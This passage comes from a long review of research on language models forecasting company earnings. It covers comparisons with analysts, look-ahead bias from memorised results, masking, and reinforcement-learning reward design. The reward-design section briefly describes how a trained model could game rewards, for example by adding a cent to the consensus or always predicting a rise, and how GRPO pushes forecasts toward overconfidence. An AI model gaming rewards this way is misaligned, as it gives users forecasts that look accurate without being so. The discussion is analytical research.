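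Analysts were more accurate on average. GPT-4 Turbo's median error was 2.5 percent of the share price, but its mean error was 7.6 percent because some of its forecasts were far off. Its average error exceeded the analysts' by 3.3 percent of the share price before the cutoff and 3.8 percent after it. For a $50 share, the gap is $1.65 to $1.90 in annual EPS. GPT-4 Turbo was still closer than the analysts in more than a quarter of cases.

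The researchers also tried and failed to reproduce the finding about direction. GPT-4 Turbo's EPS forecasts implied the right direction 49.3 percent of the time, and its answers when asked for the direction outright were right 47.7 percent of the time. Analysts were right 71.1 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that their result differs from the original because of the samples, the periods, the wording of the task, and the chance that a model's training data included past results.

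Analysts get the direction of earnings right 53 percent of the time in one study and 71 percent in the press-release test. That gap is larger than the one between the two estimates for GPT, and memorisation can't explain it. The press-release test used analysts' forecasts of GAAP EPS and a much more recent period. Either could have helped the analysts, but nobody has worked out how much each difference matters. Until someone does, the 53 percent figure applies only to that study's sample and scoring method.

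Much of the revision concerns when GPT's forecasts can be trusted. GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose sentences that came early in the release, were easy to read and contained company guidance. Its forecasts were more accurate when it chose readable sentences and less accurate when it concentrated on negative ones. The average error was 11.7 percent of the share price when none of its three financial measures matched those that analysts forecast for the same company, and 6.1 percent when all three did.

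The researchers used these patterns to build a reliability score from 0 to 7. A forecast gets up to three points for chosen sentences that are more readable, more forward-looking and more positive than the rest of the release, up to three for measures that match the analysts', and one if GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence is above 0.7. The average error fell from about 13 percent of the share price at the lowest scores to about 3 percent at the highest.

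Such a score would be useful to an investor who has a thousand machine forecasts and time to check fifty. But it rewards features that had already been linked to small errors in the same set of forecasts, so a fair test requires new ones. Three of the seven points also depend on analysts' forecasts, so they are unavailable for companies that no analyst follows, which are the ones for which an investor would most want a machine forecast.

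GPT-4 Turbo's confidence alone is a poor guide to its accuracy. The model was more confident when it had chosen readable sentences and sensible measures, but also when it had chosen long sentences, which did not improve accuracy. Its confidence also stayed high after its knowledge cutoff, when its errors grew.

### Thirteen open models and the consensus

The largest of these tests of EPS forecasts used smaller models that anyone can download. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen of them, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Their data came from 45,964 quarterly reports that American companies filed between 2001 and 2024. The models read management's discussion of the quarter, a section that is typically about 6,500 words long.

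For the EPS test, the models also received a summary of analysts' forecasts and the company's rank among companies filing on the same day, on measures such as revenue growth and debt. They had to forecast next quarter's GAAP EPS in one of two formats. In the direct format, the model gave its own figure. In the anchored format, it gave an adjustment *d* to the analysts' consensus *c*, making the forecast *c* + *d*. The model was instructed to keep *d* close to zero unless the filing contained strong evidence for a change.

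With direct forecasts, the best models beat the median analyst in about 40 to 43 percent of cases and the most accurate analyst in about 22 to 25 percent. This is a weak result, because the models' input included the analyst consensus even in the direct format. Averaging cancels some of the analysts' individual errors, so using the consensus as the forecast would probably have done at least as well. The input also included the new quarterly report, which the company filed after the analysts had made their forecasts.

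The direct forecasts looked reasonable on average, at about the 43rd percentile of analysts' forecasts, because those that were too high for some companies offset those that were too low for others. Only 41.1 percent fell within the range of analysts' estimates for the company, while 35.0 percent were below the lowest estimate and 23.9 percent were above the highest.

Anchoring raised the share of forecasts within the range to 59.5 percent and made the forecasts less accurate. The share of cases in which a model beat the median analyst rose by about one percentage point, which could be chance, while the share in which it beat the best analyst fell by more than seven points. The fall makes sense because a forecaster usually has to depart from the consensus to beat everyone who contributed to it.

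Some arithmetic shows how a good starting point can go to waste. Let *e* be the consensus error, meaning the forecast minus the reported EPS. After an adjustment *d*, the squared error is

(*e* + *d*)² = *e*² + 2*ed* + *d*².

The last term is never negative, so it can only add to the error. An adjustment improves the forecast only if *d* has the opposite sign to *e* and is less than twice its size. If the consensus is 10 cents too low, adding 5 cents halves the error, but adding 25 cents leaves the forecast 15 cents too high, which is worse than the consensus even though the adjustment was in the right direction.

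Wang and colleagues also report that anchoring raised the mean absolute error by 10.798, but they don't give a unit. If the unit is dollars, the consensus would have had to miss by at least $7.80 more, on average, than the models' direct forecasts, because the instructions limited each adjustment to $3. Typical companies could not produce a gap that large, but a few with extreme EPS figures could. The win rates are therefore a safer guide to how much anchoring usually harms accuracy.

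Only one anchored model, the finance-specialised Llama-Fin-8B, beat the median analyst more than half the time, at 52.5 percent. Some anchored models tended to lower the consensus and others to raise it. One model's average forecast was at position 29.5 among analysts and another's was at 75.3. Like the rule of adding one cent to every consensus forecast, consistently raising the consensus slightly could win more than half of comparisons without any insight into the filings.

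### Whether training in finance helps

Five of the thirteen models had extra training in finance. For some, this included reinforcement learning on financial questions, which differs from rewarding a model for accurate earnings forecasts. Wang and colleagues compared these five with the other eight mainly on a second task, ranking companies by how their shares would perform after a filing.

Each model gave every filing a score between −1 and 1. For companies that filed on the same day, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the share returns minus the market's return. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The best average correlation for the day of the filing was 0.077. If scores and returns follow a bell curve, this corresponds to putting about 53 of every 100 pairs of companies in the right order.

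On the filing day, the finance models did better as a group by 0.006 to 0.013, depending on what other information the models had. On the following day, the differences ranged from zero to 0.004, and none was statistically reliable. The following day is the more relevant test for an investor because the filing-day return is measured from the previous day's close, so part of the price move may have happened before anyone could read the document.

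Results were equally mixed when each specialised model was compared with the general model it was built from. Fin-R1-7B usually did better than its parent model on both days. Fino1-14B did worse than its parent on the filing day, whatever information it received. Fin-o1-8B and ODA-Fin-RL-8B beat a general model of the same family and size on the filing day but mostly scored lower than it the next day. The highest individual scores all came from general-purpose models in the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

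The information given to the models made a more consistent difference. Adding a company's financial ranks to the text improved the next-day ordering for twelve of the thirteen models. Adding analysts' expectations did not improve it on average. This is surprising, because a share price should respond to the difference between what a company reports and what investors expected. Perhaps the models compared the two poorly, or perhaps the share price had already adjusted when the company announced its earnings, often before it published the full report.

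One result on this task does favour language models. On filings from 2013 to 2024, the general-purpose Qwen3-32B ranked filing-day returns better than regressions trained on earlier returns, with an average correlation of 0.101 against 0.074 for the better regression. So the same model family can extract useful information from a filing and still forecast EPS poorly.

### When the prompt or the error measure decides the result

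In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did slightly worse than analysts with the shorter prompt and clearly better with the longer one. Prompt design mattered just as much in Matthew Shaffer and Charles Wang's study of core earnings, the part of a company's profit that is likely to recur. In their experiment, GPT-4o read the annual reports of about 2,000 American companies from 2000 to 2023 (summarised in Alpha Architect, 2024).

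Shaffer and Wang first gave the model a definition of core earnings and a whole annual report, and asked it to calculate the company's core earnings. The model confused core earnings with other measures, such as cash flow, and added back interest and depreciation, which are ordinary recurring costs. They then asked the model, in three separate requests, to find unusual expenses, find unusual income, and calculate core earnings by adding the unusual expenses back to net income and subtracting the unusual income.

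The three-part version worked much better. Its mean absolute error in predicting future earnings was $1.58 a share, compared with $1.77 for ordinary GAAP net income and $1.56 for a ready-made measure from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. The language model did better than the Compustat measure on some other tests, including one that looked two years ahead. The model may be most useful to people who don't subscribe to such a database, or who want to see the reason for each adjustment. The experiment didn't include analysts, so it doesn't show whether they would have made better adjustments.

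A study of Poland, where only about a fifth of listed companies have any analyst coverage, also leaves out analysts. In *Beating the Machine*, Kuryłek (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite the quarterly EPS history and regulatory announcements of 267 companies and asked for forecasts, mainly for 2019. The study compared these forecasts with those of a seasonal random walk, which predicts that EPS will equal its value in the same quarter a year earlier.

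Gemini had the lower mean absolute error and the lower root mean squared error. The seasonal random walk won on the study's main measure, the mean arctangent absolute percentage error. For reported EPS *A* and forecast *F*, this is the average of

arctan(|*A* − *F*| / |*A*|).

The arctangent levels off as its input grows, so no single forecast can add more than about 1.57 to the total. This solves a problem with percentage errors, which become huge when a company earns almost nothing, but it also gives large errors less weight relative to small ones.

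In an invented example, two companies report EPS of 0.10 and 5.00 zlotys. The random walk forecasts 0.11 and 3.00, and Gemini forecasts 0.15 and 4.00. Gemini's mean absolute error is about half as large, 0.53 against 1.01, because its forecast for the second company is much closer. But the random walk has the lower error on the arctangent measure, 0.24 against 0.33, because Gemini's error of 0.05 zlotys on the first company is half of that company's EPS. The Polish results are consistent with this pattern. Gemini avoided some large errors in zlotys but had larger errors relative to what companies earned.

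Kuryłek concludes that simple methods remain competitive in Poland, which seems fair given how little effort a random walk takes. The sample somewhat favours simple methods because it covers a calm period and leaves out companies that stopped publishing accounts. On the other hand, Gemini's training text may have included the 2019 results, which would favour Gemini.

### Why direction tests and EPS tests disagree

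A direction test ignores the size of both the change and the error. Suppose a company's EPS was $2.00 last year. An analyst who forecasts $2.01 when the company earns $1.99 gets the direction wrong but misses by only two cents. A model that forecasts $6.00 when the company earns $2.10 gets the direction right but misses by $3.90. When EPS changes little, its direction is close to a coin toss, so the test marks analysts wrong on some excellent forecasts.

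The direction of a change in earnings can also be easy to predict when its size is not. A company that has just written off a failed factory will probably earn more next year, because the write-off will not recur. A forecaster can see that in the accounts, but whether EPS will recover to $0.50 or $3.00 depends on demand, prices and costs that the accounts do not contain.

It is possible to estimate how much a given direction score is worth in EPS terms. Suppose that rises and falls are equally likely and that predicted and actual changes follow a bell curve with correlation *r*. The chance of getting the direction right is then

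1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

Getting the direction right 60 percent of the time corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. The best EPS forecast with that correlation has a typical error of √(1 − *r*²), or 95 percent, of the error from assuming no change, so the forecaster might reduce the error by only 5 percent. At 71 percent, the analysts' score in the press-release test, the reduction is about 21 percent. These figures are rough because real earnings have more extreme changes than a bell curve allows, but they show that a score for direction can make a forecaster seem better informed than they are.

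The choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the press-release test and Kim and colleagues' study reached different results, because analysts beat GPT in the press-release test on direction as well as on EPS. The most likely other explanations are those that the press-release researchers list. The EPS tests are more relevant to someone who needs an EPS figure to value a company, and analysts usually do better in both of the EPS tests that include them.

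### The age of the models

None of these back-tests used the strongest models of late 2026. The GPT-4 version in the direction test dates from January 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite is a small, low-cost model. Some of the open models are recent, but all are far smaller than the leading systems. Kim and colleagues found that the older GPT-3.5 did considerably worse than GPT-4, while Google's Gemini Pro did about equally well, so the generation of the model matters. Stronger models may therefore exceed the 40 to 43 percent win rate against analysts.

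The advantage of step-by-step prompts has probably shrunk as well, because newer models commonly work through a problem before answering even when the user doesn't ask them to. Telling them to calculate the ratios first may now add little.

Better reasoning can't supply information that is missing from the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the direction of earnings fell by about a tenth of a percentage point a year between 1968 and 2021. It dropped sharply in 1974, 2008–09 and 2020, when recessions hit companies whose accounts had shown little sign of trouble. The trained neural network's accuracy followed a similar path. Accounts alone seem to have become slightly less informative about next year's profits, so a current model may gain more from company guidance, recent news and analysts' forecasts than from better analysis of the same accounts. Rerunning the old tests on a newer model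 would not resolve this question, because the newer model's training text covers more of the years in the test.

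## Whether language models already know the answers

A random forest trained on data up to March 2010 contains no later information, but a language model's knowledge cutoff may be years after the quarter it is tested on. A high score may then reflect recall of the result instead of forecasting. A rolling window of inputs doesn't prevent this form of look-ahead bias, because the model has already been trained on later information.

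Norbury Tools, an invented company, earned $1.10 a share in the third quarter of 2021. In October 2022 it reports $0.84 for the third quarter of 2022, after a flood closed its main factory. A researcher tests a model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. She gives it Norbury's accounts up to June 2022, which show rising sales and a growing pile of unsold tools, and asks whether third-quarter EPS will rise or fall. Everything in her prompt was public in June 2022, but the model's training text includes the October press release, news stories about the flood, and websites that list the $0.84. The model answers "fall" and gives the unsold tools as its reason.

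The answer is right and the reason is sensible, but they don't show where the forecast came from. The model may have learned the $0.84 figure in training, or only that toolmakers had a bad autumn. If its training had stopped in June 2022, it might have predicted "rise". The researcher would need that earlier version to measure the bias, and it usually doesn't exist.

A little recall can raise a score a lot. If a model recalls a share *k* of the results and gets the others right with probability *p*, its accuracy is

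*k* + (1 − *k*) × *p*.

In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 was right 60.4 percent of the time, while always predicting a rise would have been right about 55.5 percent of the time. A model that had memorized just 11 percent of the results and predicted a rise for the rest would match GPT-4's accuracy.

### What the models can recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for economic figures and share prices on particular dates. In the basic version of the test, they gave it no other information. Its answers were much worse for dates after October 2023, when its training text ends.

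| What GPT-4o had to supply | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| S&P 500 daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Month-end share price, largest fifth of companies | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Month-end share price, smallest fifth of companies | 15.2% | 97.8% |

The share-price rows start in 2014. They exaggerate the change somewhat, since a model that only remembers old prices becomes less accurate as prices move. The direction of month-to-month price changes is a fairer test. For the largest companies, GPT-4o's prices moved in the right direction 80 percent of the time before the cutoff and 46 percent after it. For the smallest companies, they did so 49 percent of the time even before the cutoff. Recall is therefore strongest for large companies in recent years, where there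 are also the most analyst forecasts to test a model against.

A language model may be able to recite a price without using it in a forecast. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) looked for forecasts that required knowledge of later events. They gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls (conference calls in which executives discuss results with investors) from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. They instructed the model to consider only information up to the call, yet 6.8 percent of its answers mentioned COVID-19, which was not named until 2020.

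They also asked the model to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, even in very close races, whose outcomes researchers usually treat as random. The biographies could have revealed some results if anyone had edited them after election day, but the COVID-19 answers can't be explained this way.

### Levy's tests with numbers

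The economist Bradford Levy tested two possible sources of language models' high scores, numerical reasoning and look-ahead bias, in *Caution Ahead* (2025; published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026). He found that the models' numerical reasoning was "extremely poor", and he doubts that they handle company accounts, which are mostly numbers, well enough to explain the scores. He also found significant look-ahead bias in commercial models, which he thinks may explain a large part of their apparent ability to predict.

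According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o performed poorly in Levy's numerical tests, and when he altered the figures in financial statements, the models' predictions became no better than chance. He suspects memorisation. Suppose Norbury's sales were $412.7 million and a researcher changes them to $413.1 million. The profit margin hardly moves, so an analyst would make the same forecast, but a model that had recognised the company from its exact sales figure could no longer do so.

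The two findings support each other. If a model is bad at arithmetic but good at predicting earnings from accounts, it may be getting its answers some other way, such as by recalling them. But altering the figures can also destroy real information. If the changes are large, or if profit no longer equals sales minus costs, a forecaster that uses only the accounts will do worse too. The collapse in accuracy is strong evidence of recall only if the altered accounts would still support the same forecast.

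Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4's written analysis, especially of financial ratios, was itself useful for predicting earnings, which counts against a pure memory explanation. Even a model that makes mistakes in exact sums may estimate ratios well enough to forecast the direction of earnings. Models have also become much better at arithmetic since GPT-4o, especially when they can run code. That weakens Levy's first objection for current systems, but not the second, because newer models have later cutoffs and so more past results in their training text.

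### How much recall changes a forecast

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to measure the effect without retraining a model. They give the model a company's name and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. It has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible word, and the researchers add up two of them:

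recall score = P(up) + P(down).

A score near 1 means the model predicts a direction confidently from its training alone. In July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares more than quadrupled at one point the next day. Given only the company and that date, Llama 3.3 assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

The researchers then checked whether the model's ordinary forecasts were better where its recall score was high. Llama 3.3 rated 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's shares. On average, each step up in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the regression accounted for recall, the difference was 0.14 points at a recall score of zero and 0.30 at a score of 1. Roughly a third of the average effect therefore depended on recall.

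In a second test, the model used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending two quarters later. Raising the recall score by one standard deviation strengthened the forecasts by 12 percent of their average effect, compared with 32 percent for headlines. The model seldom recalled capital spending, with a recall score above 0.5 for only 2.1 percent of the company-quarters.

Llama 3.3's recall scores fell almost to zero after its December 2023 training cutoff, but its forecasts kept some value. In 2024, each one-step improvement in its headline rating was associated with a next-day return 0.44 points higher, twice the earlier figure. The model was evidently drawing useful information from the headlines themselves. The comparison also shows how much predictability varies from year to year, which makes it hard to estimate look-ahead bias by subtracting one period's score from another's.

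A model's knowledge of a company can also make its forecasts worse. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 judge the sentiment of headlines as published and again with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They used headlines from the web, covering 6,723 companies, and from Thomson Reuters, covering 678 large ones. For each version, they calculated the return from buying shares in companies with good news and betting against those with bad news, ignoring trading costs.

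| Headlines | Period | Daily return, names shown | Daily return, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before the cutoff | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| Web | After the cutoff | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Hiding company names in the headlines raised returns in the period before the model's training cutoff, where look-ahead bias should have favoured the original headlines. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the news. When the drug company Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified the headline as bad news for Allergan's shares, which rose 6 percent. With the name hidden, it classified the same headline as good news. The deal collapsed months later, and GPT-3.5 may have learned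 this in training and judged the headline by the eventual outcome instead of the likely one-day return.

Only the Thomson Reuters difference before the cutoff is clearly larger than chance would produce. The experiment also measures the net result of two opposing effects, so look-ahead bias could be large and distraction even larger. A poor score on named companies in an earnings test therefore doesn't prove that a model reads accounts badly.

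### Telling the model to ignore later events

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "use only information available before 2010". It doesn't require a smaller sample or a weaker model, but it doesn't work reliably. When Sarkar and Vafa left out their instruction not to look ahead, 12.2 percent of the model's answers about 2020 mentioned COVID-19. Including it removed a little under half of those mentions.

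Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it for US economic growth in each quarter. When they put this rule only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, the model's answers correctly placed growth above or below 2.5 percent for 97.6 percent of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent of later quarters. When they repeated the rule in the question, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was correct for 69 percent of the other 13.

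That looks more like forgetting, but a model that still stored the answers and had been trained not to output them would behave the same way. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that a model's outputs alone cannot show what it would have forecast without the later information. The same objection applies to fine-tuning a model to "forget" a period, unless someone can inspect what the training removed.

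### Hiding names and dates

Masking removes the names, dates and other details that could identify a company. If it worked, it would be the best way to keep a model from recalling the answers in a back-test, because it keeps the full sample and lets researchers use the strongest models. Kim and colleagues relied on it and concluded that GPT-4's predictions did not come from memory of its training data.

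GPT-4's accuracy fell during the recessions of 2008–09 and 2020, which suggests that it was mostly working from the accounts. A model that remembered the results should have done well in those years, since the press covered them so heavily. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.3's recall of capital spending was highest in 2020, with another peak in 2008.

Masking also hides a company's identity fairly well in short texts. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o single masked headlines, it named the company correctly 7.5 percent of the time for the largest tenth of companies and about 1 percent or less for the smaller half. Masking is much less effective in longer texts. GPT-4o identified the company from executives' masked remarks in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings call in the sample.

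| Company size | Named the company | Named the year | Named the quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small | 31% | 33% | 6% |

Sarkar and Vafa got a similar result with GPT-4, which named the company in 70 percent of calls when its name was removed and in 61 percent when its products were removed as well. But a model that can identify Norbury may not be able to identify the quarter, and it needs both to recall a particular EPS figure. The last column of the table is therefore the most encouraging for masking.

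Identification tests can miss cases where a model infers the outcome without naming the company, though. A model that works out only that the text is about an airline in early 2020 can probably predict what happened next. A model that fails to name the company in response to one prompt might also name it in response to another. Accounts are especially hard to anonymise because their exact figures can identify the company. A sales figure may appear beside the company's name on hundreds of web pages, and Levy's tests with altered statements suggest that models use such matches. Researchers could convert every figure to a percentage of sales, which would remove the exact amounts and keep most of the ratios.

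Masking removes useful information. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" may be good news at a manufacturer and bad news at a technology company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a smartphone maker reporting weak Chinese demand in late 2018. Those details could help a forecaster, but they are also enough to identify Apple.

### Testing only after the cutoff

A model cannot recall a result that did not exist when its training ended. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) think economists can manage leakage by choosing the model and research design carefully. The simplest such design is to test the model on results from after its training cutoff. Recording forecasts before the results come out is more reliable still, because nobody has to trust the stated cutoff. Cutoffs can be unclear. For example, Llama 2's main training text ended in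 September 2022, but its later tuning used data up to July 2023. A tester also has to switch off web search, or the model may look the result up.

The price is a much smaller sample. If a model predicts direction correctly in 60 percent of 400 cases, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 4.8 percentage points.

The true accuracy could be as low as 55.2 percent, which is no better than always predicting a rise. With 1,600 cases the margin of error shrinks to 2.4 points, but only if the cases are independent. Companies reporting in the same quarter are not fully independent because they share the same economy, so even a test on three thousand companies in one good year only provides evidence about that year. The newest models also have the fewest earnings results after their training cutoffs, so a longer test requires an older, weaker model.

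Sarkar and Vafa recommend that researchers at least report scores from before and after the cutoff separately. Lopez-Lira and colleagues would make the later sample the main test. They object to using a small later sample only to check a large earlier one, because the later score is so uncertain that similar scores prove little. Their approach seems right for any claim that a model beats analysts, though a large drop after the cutoff is still a useful warning.

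### Models trained only on older text

Researchers can also train a separate model for each period, using only text written before that period. A model trained on text through 2009 can forecast 2010, and a series of such models can cover decades. These models tend to be weaker, because training even one large model is expensive and this method requires many. Gao and colleagues describe a date-limited model that Kelly and co-authors trained in 2026 with 4 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama models in these tests. If a small date-limited model forecasts badly, its size may be the reason.

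The choice of training text can also leak information. Suppose someone collects only old articles about companies that still exist. Every article predates the cutoff, but small companies that failed are missing, so the model learns that small companies usually recover from a bad quarter. Sarkar and Vafa therefore ask for training text that was not selected with hindsight.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of bias in financial models. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Your LLMs Alpha Might Be Mere Memorization* describes a trading comparison in which three ordinary models lost much of their advantage in the later period. The advantage of the largest, DeepSeek 3.2, fell more than that of the smaller Llama models. The advantage of Pitinf-Large, a date-limited model, rose from 6.0 percent to 7.3 percent. These results are encouraging for date-limited models, but trading returns over two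 periods depend heavily on luck and are weak evidence of EPS accuracy.

### What remains of the published results

Of the language-model results, GPT-4's score for predicting the direction of earnings is the most vulnerable to recall, because remembering a small share of the answers would be enough to explain its lead over always predicting a rise. Its errors in recession years make it unlikely that recall explains the whole score, but the score should not count as evidence that GPT-4 beats analysts until someone repeats the test on a large sample of later results.

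When language models forecast less accurately than analysts, look-ahead bias mostly strengthens the finding. The thirteen open models' direct EPS forecasts were usually less accurate than the median analyst's, even though the models' training text largely covered the test years. Any results the models remembered should have improved their forecasts, although distraction by company names could have made them worse.

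The press-release test offers a rough measure for EPS itself. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's average error and the analysts' widened by half a percent of the share price after the model's cutoff, equivalent to 25 cents of annual EPS on a $50 share. Comparing the model with analysts in both periods allows for some quarters being harder to forecast than others. This is a modest loss of accuracy for a model that was already well behind the analysts, and one model's result can't be used to tell how much a stronger one would lose. Gao and colleagues' percentages can't be used to estimate that either, because they concern share returns and capital spending.

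Hindsight can affect only part of the work on core earnings. Copying a reported expense from an annual report requires no knowledge of the future. But a model's judgment of whether the expense is unusual can be influenced by later reports in its training data, which may show the same "one-off" cost returning every year.

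## Training language models to forecast with reinforcement learning

GPT-4 and the other language models in these back-tests were not trained on whether their own earnings forecasts came true. Reinforcement learning can provide that training by rewarding more accurate forecasts. Researchers have tried this on prediction-market questions and share prices, with modest gains. Nobody seems to have published a test on earnings, so the evidence that it would help with earnings forecasts is indirect.

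### The training loop

For earnings, one round of training would run like this:

1. Give the model what was public about a company on a certain date, and have it write several forecasts, each with its own reasoning. The forecasts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. Wait for the company to report, or look up the result if the quarter is already over.
3. Give each forecast a reward, such as minus its absolute error.
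4. Calculate each forecast's advantage, which is its reward compared with some baseline.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the words in forecasts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words in the others less likely.

The reward applies to the whole answer, so if a forecast is close to the actual result despite a muddled argument about inventories, the update makes that argument more likely too.

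Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. The advantage of forecast *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts of a company's EPS and the company reports $1.00. The rewards average −0.045 and their standard deviation is 0.035, so the $1.01 forecast, whose reward is −0.01, has an advantage of (−0.01 + 0.045) / 0.035 = 1.00. Suppose instead that the company unexpectedly settles a lawsuit in the last week of the quarter, and the one-off charge cuts its EPS to $0.94.

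| Forecast | Reward if EPS is 1.00 | Advantage | Reward if EPS is 0.94 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 1.07 |
| 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.53 |
| 1.01 | −0.01 | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 1.10 | −0.10 | −1.57 | −0.16 | −1.60 |

The $0.95 forecast now ranks first, though no public information suggested the charge was coming. The update strengthens whatever reasoning produced that forecast, perhaps a mistaken belief that sales were weakening. Scoring against adjusted EPS would exclude this charge, but not the effect of a lost shipment or a warm winter on earnings.

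Training on many results reduces the effect of luck. If $1.00 is the right forecast and unpredictable events typically move EPS by 8 cents, a forecast of $0.95 will still be closer to the actual result in about 38 percent of quarters. Over a hundred independent cases, the better forecast would be closer in most of them about 99 percent of the time. But results from the same quarter aren't independent, so training on ten thousand results from one recession could make a model's forecasts too low for every company.

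The main alternative to GRPO is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text the forecaster has processed so far. If the critic predicts −0.03 for a company and the forecast receives −0.01, the advantage is 0.02. A critic takes extra memory and its predictions can be wrong, but it provides a baseline even when the forecasts in a group are hard to compare. Both methods limit the size of each update, which reduces how much one lucky quarter can change the model. With a common setting, if a word's probability starts at 10 percent, an update gains nothing further by raising it above 12 percent.

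### What each reward encourages

Suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of earning $1.00 and a 20 percent chance of closing a factory and earning $0.50. Forecasting the median, $1.00, minimizes expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean, $0.90, minimizes expected squared error. A reward based on absolute error therefore encourages a model to forecast $1.00 and ignore the possible closure, a drawback for anyone using the forecast to value the company. Switching to squared error may not help under GRPO. When the four forecasts in a group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards gives a large miss about the same influence as a small one, and the model drifts back towards $1.00.

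A model could exploit a reward for beating the consensus, even though that reward sounds closer to the commercial goal. It could add a cent to the consensus forecast, which beats the consensus most of the time for large American companies. A developer might instead reward the consensus error minus the model's error. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to penalizing the model's absolute error, because the consensus error is the same for every forecast in a group and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

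Rewarding only the direction of earnings doesn't train the model to predict the amount, and it encourages the model to always predict a rise. If all four forecasts in a group predict the same direction, they receive equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that company.

Developers can reward probability forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The Brier rule gives a reward of −(*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a company has an 80 percent chance of beating the consensus, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 0.8 and 0.20 for stating 1.0. With absolute error, the average penalty would be 0.32 for stating 0.8 and 0.20 for stating 1.0, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

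GRPO can distort the incentives created by even a proper scoring rule. The next table applies the Brier rule to a group of three forecasts for the same company, whose true chance is 0.8.

| Stated probability | Advantage if it beats | Advantage if it misses | Average advantage | Average without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.31 | 1.20 | −0.81 | −0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 |
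| 0.9 | 1.11 | −1.25 | 0.64 | −0.003 |

When the company beats the consensus, the three rewards are close together, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences. When it misses, the rewards are far apart, and the division shrinks the heavy penalty for stating 0.9. On average, the update favours 0.9, whereas without the division it would favour the correct answer.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this bias and showed that it grows as it makes forecasts more extreme. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed its forecasts to the allowed limits of 1 percent and 99 percent. They then trained a small language model to predict the results of gene experiments. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 29 percentage points under GRPO, and by about 4 points under PPO or GRPO without the division.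 All versions picked the more likely outcome 67 or 68 percent of the time, so a test of direction accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

### Prediction-market questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found the same overconfidence in a 14-billion-parameter model they trained on real events. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, gave the model news headlines from before each forecast date, and rewarded it using the Brier rule. They showed it each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorise the outcomes.

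With ordinary GRPO, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut that share to 8 percent, but the model began writing broken sentences and switching between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues reduced both problems by adding penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language passages and answers without an explanation.

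Their two best models also trained on about 100,000 machine-generated questions. One used GRPO without the division. The other used ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline, and combined seven forecasts per question. The test had 1,265 later questions. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
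| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
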